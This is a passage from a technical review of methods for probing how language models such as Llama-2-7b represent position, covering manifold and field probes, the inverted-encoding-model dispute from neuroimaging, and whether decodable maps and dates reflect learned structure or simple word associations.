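The first part depends only on the position $x$, and the second depends on everything else in the input, such as the type of place and the wording of its name. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network adds its representations of different properties in this way. As $x$ varies, $\phi(x)$ traces the representation manifold. Coordinate $i$ of $\phi(x)$ is the tuning curve of unit $i$, apart from a constant.

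Modell writes the manifold as a sum of a few functions of position, each with its own direction in activation space:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k\,q_k(x)$$

This resembles the earlier regression on basis functions, except that the probe learns the functions instead of the analyst choosing them. All the units share these functions, so if $d$ is 5, every unit's tuning curve is a mixture of the same five.

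To find each function, the probe looks for a function $q$ and a weighted sum of activations that agree as closely as possible over the $M$ inputs:

$$\min_{q,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(q(x_m) - w^\top a_m - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_q\int q''(x)^2\,dx$$

Ridge regression on latitude solves the same problem with $q$ fixed in advance. When $q$ is learned, it needs constraints, because $q = 0$ with $w = 0$ would fit perfectly. Modell therefore requires $q$ to have mean 0 and mean square 1 over the data, and each later function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Without the two penalties, this is canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding correlated patterns in two sets of measurements.

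The last term penalises curvature. The penalty is zero for a straight line, and for a wave of fixed height it grows 16-fold when the frequency doubles. It smooths out detail that the data do not support, which matters because the functions are otherwise very flexible. Modell builds them from cubic B-splines, which are bump-shaped splines. For dates, there are 280 knots (joining points) over 70 years, so each bump is only about a year wide. For places, Modell multiplies splines in latitude by splines in longitude, with 40 and 80 knots respectively.

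The problem has an exact solution. Let $G$ hold the values of the basis functions at each input and $A$ the activations, both with their column means subtracted, and let $S$ be the matrix that turns spline coefficients into the curvature penalty. Ridge regression from the activations multiplies any list of target values by the matrix

$$P = A(A^\top A + \lambda_w I)^{-1}A^\top$$

The coefficients $\beta$ of the best functions then solve a generalised eigenvalue problem:

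$$\big[G^\top(I-P)G + \lambda_q S\big]\beta = \nu\,\tfrac{1}{M}G^\top G\,\beta$$

The matrix $I - P$ keeps the part of a function that the activations do not predict, so the solutions with the smallest $\nu$ are the most predictable functions. If both penalties are zero, $\nu/M$ equals $1 - R^2$ on the training data.

In practice, Modell prefers to reach the same solution in steps. The procedure starts with a function of position and fits a ridge regression that predicts its values from the activations. It then fits a smooth curve to those predictions, rescales the curve and repeats. Each round moves the target towards something the activations can predict. The procedure also chooses both penalties again in each round, using a standard statistical criterion, so different functions can be smoothed by different amounts.

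The probe gives two directions for each function. The weights $w_k$ are used to read the function from the activations. The tuning curves depend on the second direction, $u_k$, which describes how the activations move when the function changes. It is the average of the centred activations weighted by $q_k$. As with the two voxels described earlier, a unit that carries only noise can have a large weight in $w_k$ even though its entry in $u_k$ is zero.

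Modell proves that the method recovers $\phi$ exactly with unlimited data if the activations are such a sum and position is independent of everything else in the input.

### The fit to Llama-2-7b

Modell applied the probe to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, filtered to 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Modell used half of each list for training and half for testing.

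For dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year at every layer, so the flexible probe supports the straight-line result. The second function has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it must rise over some years and fall over others, and a ridge probe for the year would miss it.

For places, the most predictable function had a higher test $R^2$ than either latitude or longitude. This is partly because the method selects the function that the activations predict best, from a set that includes latitude, longitude and every tilted axis between them. If Llama-2 represented a north-west to south-east axis slightly more precisely than other directions, position along that axis would have a higher $R^2$ than either coordinate, even though it is a linear function of them. Three functions of location were also much more predictable than the rest at every layer. This result is more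 informative, because a flat map would have only two such functions and the third suggests that the map is bent.

The learned functions are not unique, because any rotation of them describes the same manifold. Modell used Varimax, a rotation from factor analysis chosen to make each function large in a few places and close to zero elsewhere. After rotation, many of the top 32 functions for places each picked out a single US state. The top five for dates roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

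The five rotated functions separate the decades quite roughly, with test $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44 and an average of 0.39. At that average, the typical error is about 78% of the function's standard deviation, so many works would be placed in the wrong decade. Rotation leaves the average $R^2$ of a set of uncorrelated functions unchanged, so the original five must also average about 0.39. If the first of them scores about 0.79, as release year did in Gurnee and Tegmark's work, the other four average about 0.29. Llama-2-7b therefore represents the year fairly well along one direction, but the bends in the curve much less well.

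The probe returns a curve and a linear estimate of where an activation lies on it, but not a posterior over positions. An analyst could compute a posterior from the learned functions by treating the $d$ predicted values as the data. The noise covariance would then have 15 distinct entries for five functions or 528 for 32, instead of 8.4 million for a full layer. The analyst would have to correct for shrinkage, because a regression with an $R^2$ of 0.4 predicts, on average, only 0.4 times the function's true value at a given position.

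### Is a code organised by state smooth tuning to location?

Broad bumps blur any jump at a border, so it matters whether the activations follow state borders. The rotated functions do not show whether the activations do.

The size of the patches depends on how many functions the analyst keeps. If 32 functions divide the 48 contiguous states between them, each covers about one and a half states on average, but smooth tuning without borders could give patches of roughly that size too. Likewise, five functions over 70 years average 14 years each. Many of the patches match particular states, which is some evidence for borders, but the curvature penalty smooths any edge, so the maps cannot show how sharply a patch ends.

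The number of predictable functions does not settle it either, because narrow bumps also need many functions. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that narrower tuning curves produce a more curved manifold, which takes up more dimensions. For example, if units with Gaussian tuning curves evenly cover a circle and each curve has a standard deviation of 60 degrees, two dimensions hold about 96% of the variance between positions. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, reaching 97% takes eight dimensions.

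Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with missing regions is more useful. If Llama-2-7b gave each state an unrelated direction and represented nothing else about location, a probe trained without Ohio would have no basis for placing it. But the average proximity error was 0.192 for missing states, against 0.144 for states included in training and 0.5 for random guessing. The activations must therefore contain something that relates states to their neighbours. This could be smooth tuning to location, or a set of overlapping regions such as the Midwest and New England. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a mesh, representing each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. This mesh could be smooth in some parts and stepped in others.

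Distances along the fitted sheet would give a more direct test. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the cosine similarity of two activations may reflect the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. El Paso is closer to San Diego than to Houston, which is in the same state. A smooth map should therefore make El Paso more similar to San Diego, while a code for states should make it more similar to Houston. A better test would compare many pairs of towns the same distance apart, half of them on opposite sides of a state border. The analyst would need to measure similarity between the raw activations, because smoothing blurs the fitted sheet.

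If the jumps are real, the analyst can add one column per state to the basis and use the bumps to describe variation within states.

### A separate direction for each region

Linear field probes don't require choosing a smooth basis. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced them as an extension of linear probing. An ordinary linear probe has one weight vector for latitude, whereas a field probe has a weight vector $\Psi(x)$ for every position $x$ and gives that position the score $a^\top\Psi(x)$. Together, these vectors form a copy of the variable's whole space inside activation space.

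Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this copy determines which functions of the variable a linear readout can represent. For the circle with three harmonics, any linear readout of the activations is a sum of three waves, so no single direction can pick out a sector 10 degrees wide, however much data the analyst has.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-3.2-1B's number lists. It is a field probe, with one weight vector for each of nine means from 300 to 700. They also tried nine separate yes-or-no classifiers, but these were worse at separating the means.

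Sarfati and colleagues use four tests of whether the nine vectors form a field. One is accuracy, which they call separability. Accuracy is not enough by itself, since a classifier for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons could score just as well. The other three tests are the properties described earlier: the weight vectors change smoothly with the mean (continuity), the analyst can estimate a vector from its neighbours (interpolation), and probes for one pair of means work only on nearby pairs (local transfer).

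The field for the mean passed all four. Continuity is more convincing here than it would be for the Manifold Probe, which has smoothness built in, because the classifier was trained without any information that 350 lies between 300 and 400. However, the means were 50 apart, so the test could have missed a jump or a wiggle between neighbouring values.

Local transfer is meant to show curvature. If the curve turns by 30 degrees from each pair of values to the next, a probe aligned with the first pair keeps 87% of the separation at the second pair, 50% at the third and none at the fourth. The test only works if the analyst resets the decision threshold for each pair. With a threshold fixed between 300 and 350, the probe would fail to distinguish 400 from 450 even if the code were perfectly straight, because both values lie on the same side of the threshold.

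The classifier's weight vectors can form a different shape from the activations. Sarfati and colleagues illustrate this with activations spread over a spiral surface. If the values change only along the spiral's axis, all the weight vectors point along one line, even though the activations wind through three dimensions. Likewise, the tuning-based probe's readout weights $\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ can differ in shape from its tuning curves $f(x)$, since correlated noise can stretch or flatten one relative to the other. To get tuning curves, an analyst should therefore average the activations at each value instead of plotting the classifier's weights.

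Sarfati and colleagues also counted how many dimensions the weight vectors span. The number grew from layer to layer, except at the last layer. They suggest that deeper layers encode more features. But trained weights also depend on settings such as weight decay, so the count may partly reflect how they trained the classifier.

Both methods have been used for steering, which is a separate test of whether the model uses the curve.

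### How much data the methods need

Modell warns that the Manifold Probe needs many more examples than the layer has units, which could mean tens of thousands for the largest models. A result in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) helps explain why. In a space of $N$ dimensions, a linear readout can assign any values to up to $N$ independent points. With 4,000 places and 4,096 units, an unpenalised probe could therefore fit every function of location perfectly on the training data, so latitude would fit no better than a random pattern. Penalties help, but the learned functions then depend heavily on them. Modell's fit to US places used about 8,700 training examples, or roughly two per unit.

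Slatton and colleagues also study inputs that vary in other ways at each position. The readout has to ignore that variation, and it needs more units as the variation grows or spreads over more dimensions. In recordings from monkeys looking at objects on changing backgrounds, decoding an object's size and position took fewer neurons in a later visual area than in an earlier one. For a language model, this suggests choosing a layer where position is easy to separate from the name's other features, not just one where it is present.

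For smaller datasets, Modell suggests reducing the activations to their principal components first. This can discard information about position if the activations vary more with other properties, as they did with the type of name in Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

A field probe needs enough examples from each region to train that region's vector. Nine means are easy to estimate, but a 10-by-10 map in a layer of 4,096 units needs 409,600 weights, and the squares over the sea would have no data.

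### When position is not independent of the rest

The proof behind the Manifold Probe also requires position to be independent of everything else in the input. If it is not, the average activation at a position is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \phi(x) + \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid x]$$

and the second term no longer stays constant. Anything in a name that becomes more or less common from place to place ends up in the fitted curve.

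Real names often break this assumption. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world list ended with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". They rearranged these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, where they record the activation, would not be the state. But attention can still carry information from "Iowa" to the last token. Their US list drew partly on the world list, so some of the functions that pick out states may reflect state names in the text. The US list also included zip codes, whose first digit indicates a group of states, although Modell's filtering may have removed them.

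The dates have a similar problem. The inputs include the creator, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and most artists work for only a few decades, so a probe could score well just by recognising the artist. Gurnee and Tegmark prevented this by keeping all of a creator's works on the same side of the split between training and test data. But a probe could still use the name to estimate the date, because artists from the same period may have similar kinds of names.

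Even when the inputs are independent, the two parts may not add. Sarfati and colleagues tested this for the mean and spread of their number lists. They fitted one curve to activations for lists with different means and another to activations for lists with different spreads, then added the two to predict the activations for new combinations. The predictions did not match the true averages. In such a case, the Manifold Probe still recovers an average curve, but the curve for a particular context may have a different shape.

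An analyst could reduce the problem with place names by fitting the probe only to names that do not mention a state or province, which would leave about three quarters of the world list. But many of the excluded places are obscure, so the resulting curves might not hold for the least-known places.

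## Does the recovered curve describe the network or the analyst's assumptions?

Part of a recovered tuning curve's shape may come from the analyst's choice of basis functions or noise model rather than from the network. Between 2017 and 2019, brain-imaging researchers argued about this problem with the inverted encoding model, a method closely related to the tuning-based probe.

### The inverted encoding model

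The method starts like the regression on basis functions, by treating each voxel's response as a weighted sum of idealised channels. A channel is a hypothetical group of neurons with a tuning curve that the analyst chooses, such as a bump centred at 45 degrees. Let $V_1$ hold the measured responses, with one row per voxel and one column per trial, and let $C_1$ hold the responses the channels should give on the same trials. The model is $V_1 = WC_1$ plus noise, and least squares gives the weights:

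$$\hat W = V_1C_1^\top(C_1C_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The tuning-based probe would now compare candidate positions. The inverted encoding model instead solves for the channel responses that best explain some new measurements $V_2$:

$$\hat C_2 = (\hat W^\top\hat W)^{-1}\hat W^\top V_2$$

The analyst shifts each trial's inferred channel activity so that the channel tuned to the true stimulus is in the centre, then averages over trials. The result is usually a bump that looks like a cell's tuning curve, but its height is the inferred activity of hypothetical channels, not the measured activity of a cell.

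*Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width* (Liu, Cable and Gardner, 2017) tested what the bump's width reveals. In animals, lowering the contrast of a striped pattern weakens a visual neuron's response but does not broaden its tuning to the angle of the stripes. Liu and colleagues showed six people stripes at eight angles and fitted eight channels to the activity in their primary visual cortex. The bump's half-width was 25.6 degrees at high contrast and 42.0 degrees at low contrast, as if the neurons' tuning had broadened.

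They then simulated 100 voxels, each a random mixture of neurons with fixed tuning, and set the noise to match the high-contrast data. When they reduced every neuron's response by 42.2%, the drop they had measured in the scanner, the bump broadened about as much as in the real data. A weaker signal could therefore explain the result without any change in tuning.

A likely reason is that errors in the fitted weights inflate $\hat W^\top\hat W$, which the formula divides by. Each component of the reconstruction then shrinks by a factor of roughly $s/(s+e)$, where $s$ is the squared size of its true weights and $e$ is the squared size of the errors. Suppose $e$ is 1, and $s$ is 10 for the broad part of the bump and 1 for the fine detail. The reconstruction keeps 91% of the broad part and 50% of the detail. If responses fall by 42.2%, $s$ drops to 3.3 and 0.33, and the reconstruction keeps 77%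 and 25%. The detail shrinks proportionally more than the broad part, so the reconstructed bump is wider.

Without noise, the method returns the analyst's channels. With eight angles and eight channels, the model can match any set of average responses exactly, and putting $V_2 = WC_2$ into the formula gives $\hat C_2 = C_2$. In the simulations, the bump therefore depended less on the neurons' tuning as the data improved.

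### The dispute over what it shows

In *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) accepted the simulations but said the method was never meant to measure single neurons. Many patterns of neural activity can produce the same voxel responses, so no analysis of voxels can recover the neurons' tuning. In their view, the reconstruction describes how well the population as a whole represents the stimulus. They also objected that Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate model at each contrast, so the broadening could have come from the training data or the test data. They recommended fitting one model on neutral or balanced data and applying it to every condition.

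*Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* simulates two opposite accounts of which neurons expectation suppresses most. In higher visual areas, both could match the direction of every measured effect, so direction alone can't distinguish them. Hays and Soto use behaviour as extra evidence in *Leveraging Psychophysics to Infer the Mechanisms of Encoding Change in Vision*. They simulated eight ways tuning could change and found that people's thresholds for noticing small differences should distinguish all but two of them.

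Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, argued that the population-level interpretation fails as well. Let $H$ be any invertible matrix, and replace the channels $C$ with the mixtures $HC$. The new weights are $\hat WH^{-1}$, and the predictions are unchanged because

$$(\hat WH^{-1})(HC) = \hat WC$$

This holds even for stimuli that were not in the training data. Inverting the new model gives

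$$(H^{-\top}\hat W^\top\hat WH^{-1})^{-1}H^{-\top}\hat W^\top V_2 = H(\hat W^\top\hat W)^{-1}\hat W^\top V_2 = H\hat C_2$$

The two models fit equally well, but the second reconstruction is $H$ times the first, so its shape follows the choice of channels.

Suppose an analyst describes a network using two channels, $c_1$, which is strongest at the left end of a track, and $c_2$, which is strongest at the right end. One unit's activation is $2c_1 + c_2$ and another's is $c_1 + 3c_2$. A second analyst describes the same units using the sum and difference of the two channels instead.

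| Position | Activations of the two units | First analyst: $c_1$, $c_2$ | Second analyst: $c_1+c_2$, $c_1-c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 1.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Right | 1, 3 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

The first analyst finds two place-like signals, while the second finds a constant and a steady slope, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 for the first unit and 2 and −1 for the second unit. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, so we cannot use goodness of fit to choose between them.

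Gardner and Liu demonstrated the problem with simulated neurons that each had one peak and channels that each had two peaks about 67 degrees apart. The reconstruction had two peaks when there was little noise but only one when there was more. An analyst could have reported this effect of noise as a change in the neural code.

In their reply, *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) argued that every analysis depends on a model and that the reconstruction is unique once the analyst has fixed the channels. Even a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene it responds to, could be described in terms of waves instead of places. They also argued that comparisons between conditions remain informative when the model is held fixed. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly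 in one condition as in the other, and the reconstruction was larger in that condition whether the channels had one peak or two.

A uniform increase is the easiest case for their argument, because it is still a uniform increase after multiplying by $H$. Other changes are harder to describe. Suppose the first analyst's reconstruction at the left end goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), which looks like broader tuning. The second analyst's then goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.6), which looks like a weaker slope. Both analysts correctly see a change, and Sprague and colleagues are right that a fixed model can detect it, but whether to call it broadening depends on the channels.

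The comparison with receptive fields also misses a difference between tuning curves and reconstructed channel responses. If $c(x)$ is the list of channel responses at $x$, the fitted tuning curves $f(x) = \hat Wc(x)$ do not depend on $H$. Similarly, a receptive field is still the same function of position when it is written as a sum of waves. But the reconstructed channel responses have no form that stays the same for every choice of channels.

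Sprague and colleagues agree that a smooth reconstruction from smooth channels is no evidence for a smooth code. But they argue that a graded reconstruction from "stick" channels, each of which responds to a single stimulus value, does suggest that neighbouring values produce similar activity. This test works only because the data are noisy, since in simulations by Liu and colleagues even stick channels gave narrower reconstructions as the fit improved. A more direct test is to compare the average activations at neighbouring positions.

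### What carries over to artificial networks

Fitting a model to a single unit can mislead, even though an analyst can record every unit of an artificial network and doesn't have to infer the responses of single cells from voxels. According to *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, if the model has the wrong form, the estimated receptive field depends on which stimuli the experimenter used. For example, a straight line fitted to a unit whose activation peaks at position 50 will rise if the data cover positions 0 to 50 and fall if they cover 50 to 100.

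The coordinates of a residual stream are partly arbitrary, so analysts often want a description of the whole layer. In that case, Gardner and Liu's objection applies to any reconstruction of channels. It mostly does not apply to the tuning-based probe, because mixing the basis functions doesn't change the predicted activations or the residuals, and so doesn't change the posterior. The posterior Gardner and Liu computed from their two-peaked channels had one peak, at the true angle.

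There are two exceptions. A ridge penalty acts on the weights, so mixing the basis functions changes the fit unless the mixing is a rotation. The structured covariance from the tilt-illusion work has the same problem because its term $\sigma^2B^\top B$ depends on the weights. Sprague and colleagues warn that ignoring this can greatly change decoding accuracy.

Within one network, an analyst can easily follow the advice to use one fixed model by fitting the curves on a balanced mixture of prompt formats and then applying them to each format. The same curves can't be applied to two networks with different units. If one network gives a broader posterior than the other, the reason may just be that its activations are noisier.

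### What the width of a posterior means

The width of the posterior is also partly the analyst's doing. With a uniform prior, Gaussian noise and activations that fit the curves well, the posterior variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(x \mid a) \approx \frac{1}{f'(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}f'(x)}$$

where $f'(x)$ is the rate at which the predicted activations change with position. Both $f'$ and $\Sigma$ come from the analyst's fit. In the earlier example with three units, a noise level of 0.1 gave a posterior standard deviation of 2.5 at position 40. If the analyst had estimated the noise at 0.2, the same activations would have given 5.0.

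The noise estimate depends on the training inputs. An analyst who puts city names into a hundred different sentences will measure more scatter than one who uses a single template, and will get wider posteriors from the same network.

A change in the posterior's width from one input to the next may not reflect a change in the network's uncertainty either. If the tuning curves cover the space evenly, halving every activation makes the posterior about 1.4 times wider. But LLaMA models rescale the residual stream before passing it to each component, so the component would receive almost the same input even though the analyst's posterior had widened.

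### The functional information bottleneck

A probe can recover a posterior that the network never computed. Kalburge and Lengyel call overlooking this possibility the readout fallacy. A hidden layer passes their test, the functional information bottleneck, only if one probe can recover the correct posterior from it and another cannot reconstruct the inputs.

They applied the test to three tasks:

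- Cue combination. Two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same quantity, with strengths that vary from trial to trial, and the network estimates the quantity.
- Coordinate transformation. Each group responds to a different quantity, and the network estimates their sum.
- Kalman filtering. A recurrent network with 13 hidden units tracks a drifting quantity through 40 noisy measurements, without being told how noisy they are.

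Kalburge and Lengyel compared the trained networks with artificial codes. A "copycat" passes its inputs along unchanged or, in the tracking task, keeps only the latest measurements. A probabilistic population code holds the logarithm of the posterior and little else. A "mean-oracle" always has the correct posterior mean but uses the same width on every trial.

In the first two tasks, the probes recovered the posterior fairly well from the trained networks. They also recovered the inputs about as well from these networks as from the copycat, so the networks had mostly rearranged their inputs. When Kalburge and Lengyel tested the cue-combination networks on stronger signals than those used in training, the networks discarded information late in training but ended up close to the mean-oracle, keeping the best estimate but not its uncertainty.

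The recurrent networks discarded some of their inputs, though less than an ideal filter would. Their posteriors were harder to recover than those of either the copycat or the population code. Even with the hidden layer cut to five units, too few to store the measurements needed, the networks represented uncertainty no better than the copycat did.

Kalburge and Lengyel also tried a weaker requirement, that a linear probe can read the posterior while other information remains elsewhere in the layer. The cue-combination networks met it, but so did the copycat. In the coordinate task, training did not reduce the gap between linear and nonlinear probes by more than statistical error.

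These networks were small and were trained only to give accurate estimates, so there was little pressure on them to represent uncertainty beyond what the estimate required. The result shows that good estimates do not guarantee an internal posterior, but it leaves open whether language models have one. The full test would be hard to run on a language model's knowledge of cities, because nobody knows the correct posterior given the model's information about a city such as Lyon.

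The mean-oracle is still useful there. An analyst can replace every posterior with one that has the same mean and a fixed width, then compare the scores on held-out data. If the fixed width does just as well, the variation in width adds nothing. The fixed variance should be the ordinary average of the true variances, because that minimises the loss that Kalburge and Lengyel use for their probes. Their derivation gives the harmonic mean, which is smaller. For two trials with variances of 1 and 9, the average is 5 and the harmonic mean is 1.8, so their mean-oracle does somewhat worse than it could.

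### When a line and a circle score the same

A decoding score may not show what shape a network's representation takes. For example, a language model might represent a token's place in a user-assistant exchange along a line that restarts with each exchange, or around a circle. An informal experiment on a 16-layer Llama model compared the two by assigning each token a phase, from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 over the assistant's. One linear probe predicted the phase, and another predicted its sine and cosine. Over 50 generated conversations, the two probes did about equally well, and neither beat a constant guess when the activations were shuffled.

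A helix, which combines a line with a circle, would explain the tie, but a purely linear code would also let a probe predict the cosine almost perfectly. Most of the tokens belonged to the assistant, whose turn covers only half of the circle. Over that half, the cosine rises steadily from −1 to 1, and a straight line accounts for 98.5% of its variance. The sine falls and then returns to its starting value, so a straight line accounts for none of its variance if the tokens are evenly spread. The sine's score alone would have been more informative than a combined score.

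In some pairs of principal components, the activations also traced a rough ellipse once per round. These pairs were selected partly because they had a strong wave at one cycle per round. A ramp that restarts each round also has its strongest wave at that frequency, and scrambling the activations destroys a ramp as thoroughly as a circle.

### Checks on the shape

For the chat model, a better comparison would go in the encoding direction, predicting held-out activations from the phase alone, from its sine and cosine, from all three, and from a label for whose turn it is. If adding the sine and cosine to the phase clearly improves the prediction, the code is not a straight line.

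Comparing how well rival bases predict can distinguish between them because they can produce different sets of curves. Without a regularisation penalty, bases that are invertible mixtures of one another always predict equally well. Gardner and Liu cite a comparison for colour in which six channels tuned to hues explained responses in one visual area better than four channels based on the eye's colour receptors. For position on a map, an analyst could compare broad bumps, narrow bumps and one column per state. If several bases predict equally well but give different-looking curves, the differences are not evidence about the network.

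Simulated data with known tuning can show what the method does to each kind of code. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* simulates brain recordings from neurons with even tuning, uneven tuning widths or unevenly spread preferences, then analyses them in the same way as the real ones. This narrows the possibilities but may not leave just one. Hays and Soto cite a later critique that found several kinds of change could produce the same results.

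The simulated noise also has to be realistic. *Forward models of repetition suppression depend critically on assumptions of noise* re-examines a study that used simulations to favour one account of why repeated images produce weaker responses. With less simulated noise, a rival account could also reproduce all six measured effects. The real data were much noisier than any successful simulation, so the match gave little support to either account.

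The analyst can test the procedure on an artificial code with a known shape, such as a straight line, a circle or a step at each border. Adding this code to the residuals from the fitted tuning curves gives it realistic noise, including the real correlations between units. The artificial code should account for the same share of the variance as position does in the real layer. The analyst then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. If the procedure recovers a row of bumps from an artificial straight line, a row of bumps in the real data is no evidence for place-like tuning.

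## What else can make position decodable?

A curve can pass all of these checks and still reveal little about what the network has learned. The input may already contain the position in a form that almost any network would preserve, or the words in a place's name may indicate its location. A smooth curve can also result from how often words occur together in text.

### Position in the images

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial tuning in networks that were built to recognise objects in photographs and had not been trained for such tuning. They showed the networks views of a virtual laboratory. A simulated agent took 24 pictures at each of 289 points on a 17-by-17 grid, turning 15 degrees between pictures. The grid covered a square 2 units wide in a room of about 6 by 11 units.

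They recorded the activations of one layer for each picture and fitted a penalised linear regression, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for place names. The regression predicted the agent's coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. When they trained it on the views from 30% of the points and tested it on the rest, the predictions were much better than a random guess or a guess at the centre of the square. (The points are on average about 40% of the square's width from the centre.) This was true of two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and of a vision transformer.

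It was also true of the same networks with random weights, although training did improve the results in at least one of them. An untrained network can succeed because views from neighbouring points look alike and random weights preserve much of that likeness. Take a wide layer with random Gaussian weights and the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. If two inputs point in directions separated by an angle $\theta$, in radians, the cosine similarity of their activations is approximately

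$$k(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The similarity between two inputs' activations is 1 when the inputs are identical, 0.88 when they are 30 degrees apart and 0.32 when they are 90 degrees apart. The activations therefore change gradually as the agent moves, and a regression on thousands of them can approximate the agent's coordinates.

Luo, Mok and Love also sorted the units by criteria from neuroscience. A unit was place-like if the map of its average activation contained a field of at least 10 pixels and at most half the area. It was border-like if it was sufficiently more active near one wall than in the middle, and direction-like if its activation depended strongly enough on the heading. Many units met these criteria, even in untrained networks, and most of them responded to a mixture of place and direction.

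They then removed the most place-like units and refitted the regression to the rest. The error in location hardly changed, and removing the same number of random units affected it similarly. Removing the units with the largest regression weights increased the error more, but the remaining units still carried some information about location. The number of place-like units in a layer is therefore a poor predictor of how well a probe can decode position from that layer.

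Three reviewers for the journal eLife raised objections to *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. One pointed out that the walls had distinctive patterns, which simple edge filters might distinguish, so the result might not hold in other rooms. The same reviewer noted that place cells and direction cells in rodents keep working in the dark, when an object-recognition network would have no visual information. Another asked why the study had left out grid cells.

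In the most detailed review, the reviewer questioned the units' tuning, noting that only a small minority were place-like whichever way the agent faced and that the examples were more weakly tuned than real place cells. Some border-like units seemed to respond to a wall seen from one particular angle. The reviewer also thought it unsurprising that a regression could find the position from many weakly tuned units, and said this did not measure spatial cognition.

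In a provisional reply, the researchers said they had offered the networks as null models, not as models of the brain. On this view, anyone who claims a special role for a type of cell should first show that those cells do more than a network with no spatial task. The researchers planned to vary the room and blur the images.

Most of these objections limit what the result implies about brains, but the warning about probes still holds. If good decoding from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, a good probe score is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Two of the objections also suggest tests for artificial networks. An analyst can fit tuning curves to views facing north and test them on views facing south, since a unit tuned to location should respond in the same places whichever way the agent faces. If the network has a memory, the analyst can blank out the images for a while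 and check whether the probe still decodes the agent's position.

### Position in the words

The words that tend to appear near a place's name in text may be enough to locate the place. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to occur with, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz represented each name in two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists by the average of its words' vectors, without running any network on the name, and fitted the same kind of ridge probe as they did.

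Three sets of static vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and the year of death of historical figures with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. For Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. Simple associations therefore account for much of the score, but not all of it.

Some of the signal comes from how similar place names are to ordinary words. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. The names of places in the far south are closer to "dengue". A place name's similarity to a single such word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

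Averages of word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they cannot tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, a tool that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These are the results for the places that have such a vector:

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error (km) |
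|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few names placed on the wrong continent can offset better predictions for most of the others. Pythia probably makes more of these large errors than the article vectors do. Llama-2-7B does better than the article vectors on both measures.

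For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80, compared with 0.74 for Pythia and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. The difference from Llama-2-7B was within statistical error.

The article vectors have advantages over the transformers. Each one already identifies the right place or person, and they are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists. Links between articles probably add some geographic information too, since an article about a town often links to its county and neighbours. Barenholtz treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the name has been matched to the right article.

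The transformers' input embeddings account for only part of their accuracy. When Barenholtz averaged these embeddings over all the tokens of a name, the scores for coordinates were only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as for static vectors. The rest comes from the layers that process the name in context. The size of the layers does not explain the gain, because Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 with its activations reduced to 300 principal components.

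### How much of the score is the country?

Predicting each place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than Llama-2-7B's, and they support Gurnee and Tegmark's concern that a probe could score well on a world map using only country information. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all variation within countries, yet it raised the score from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

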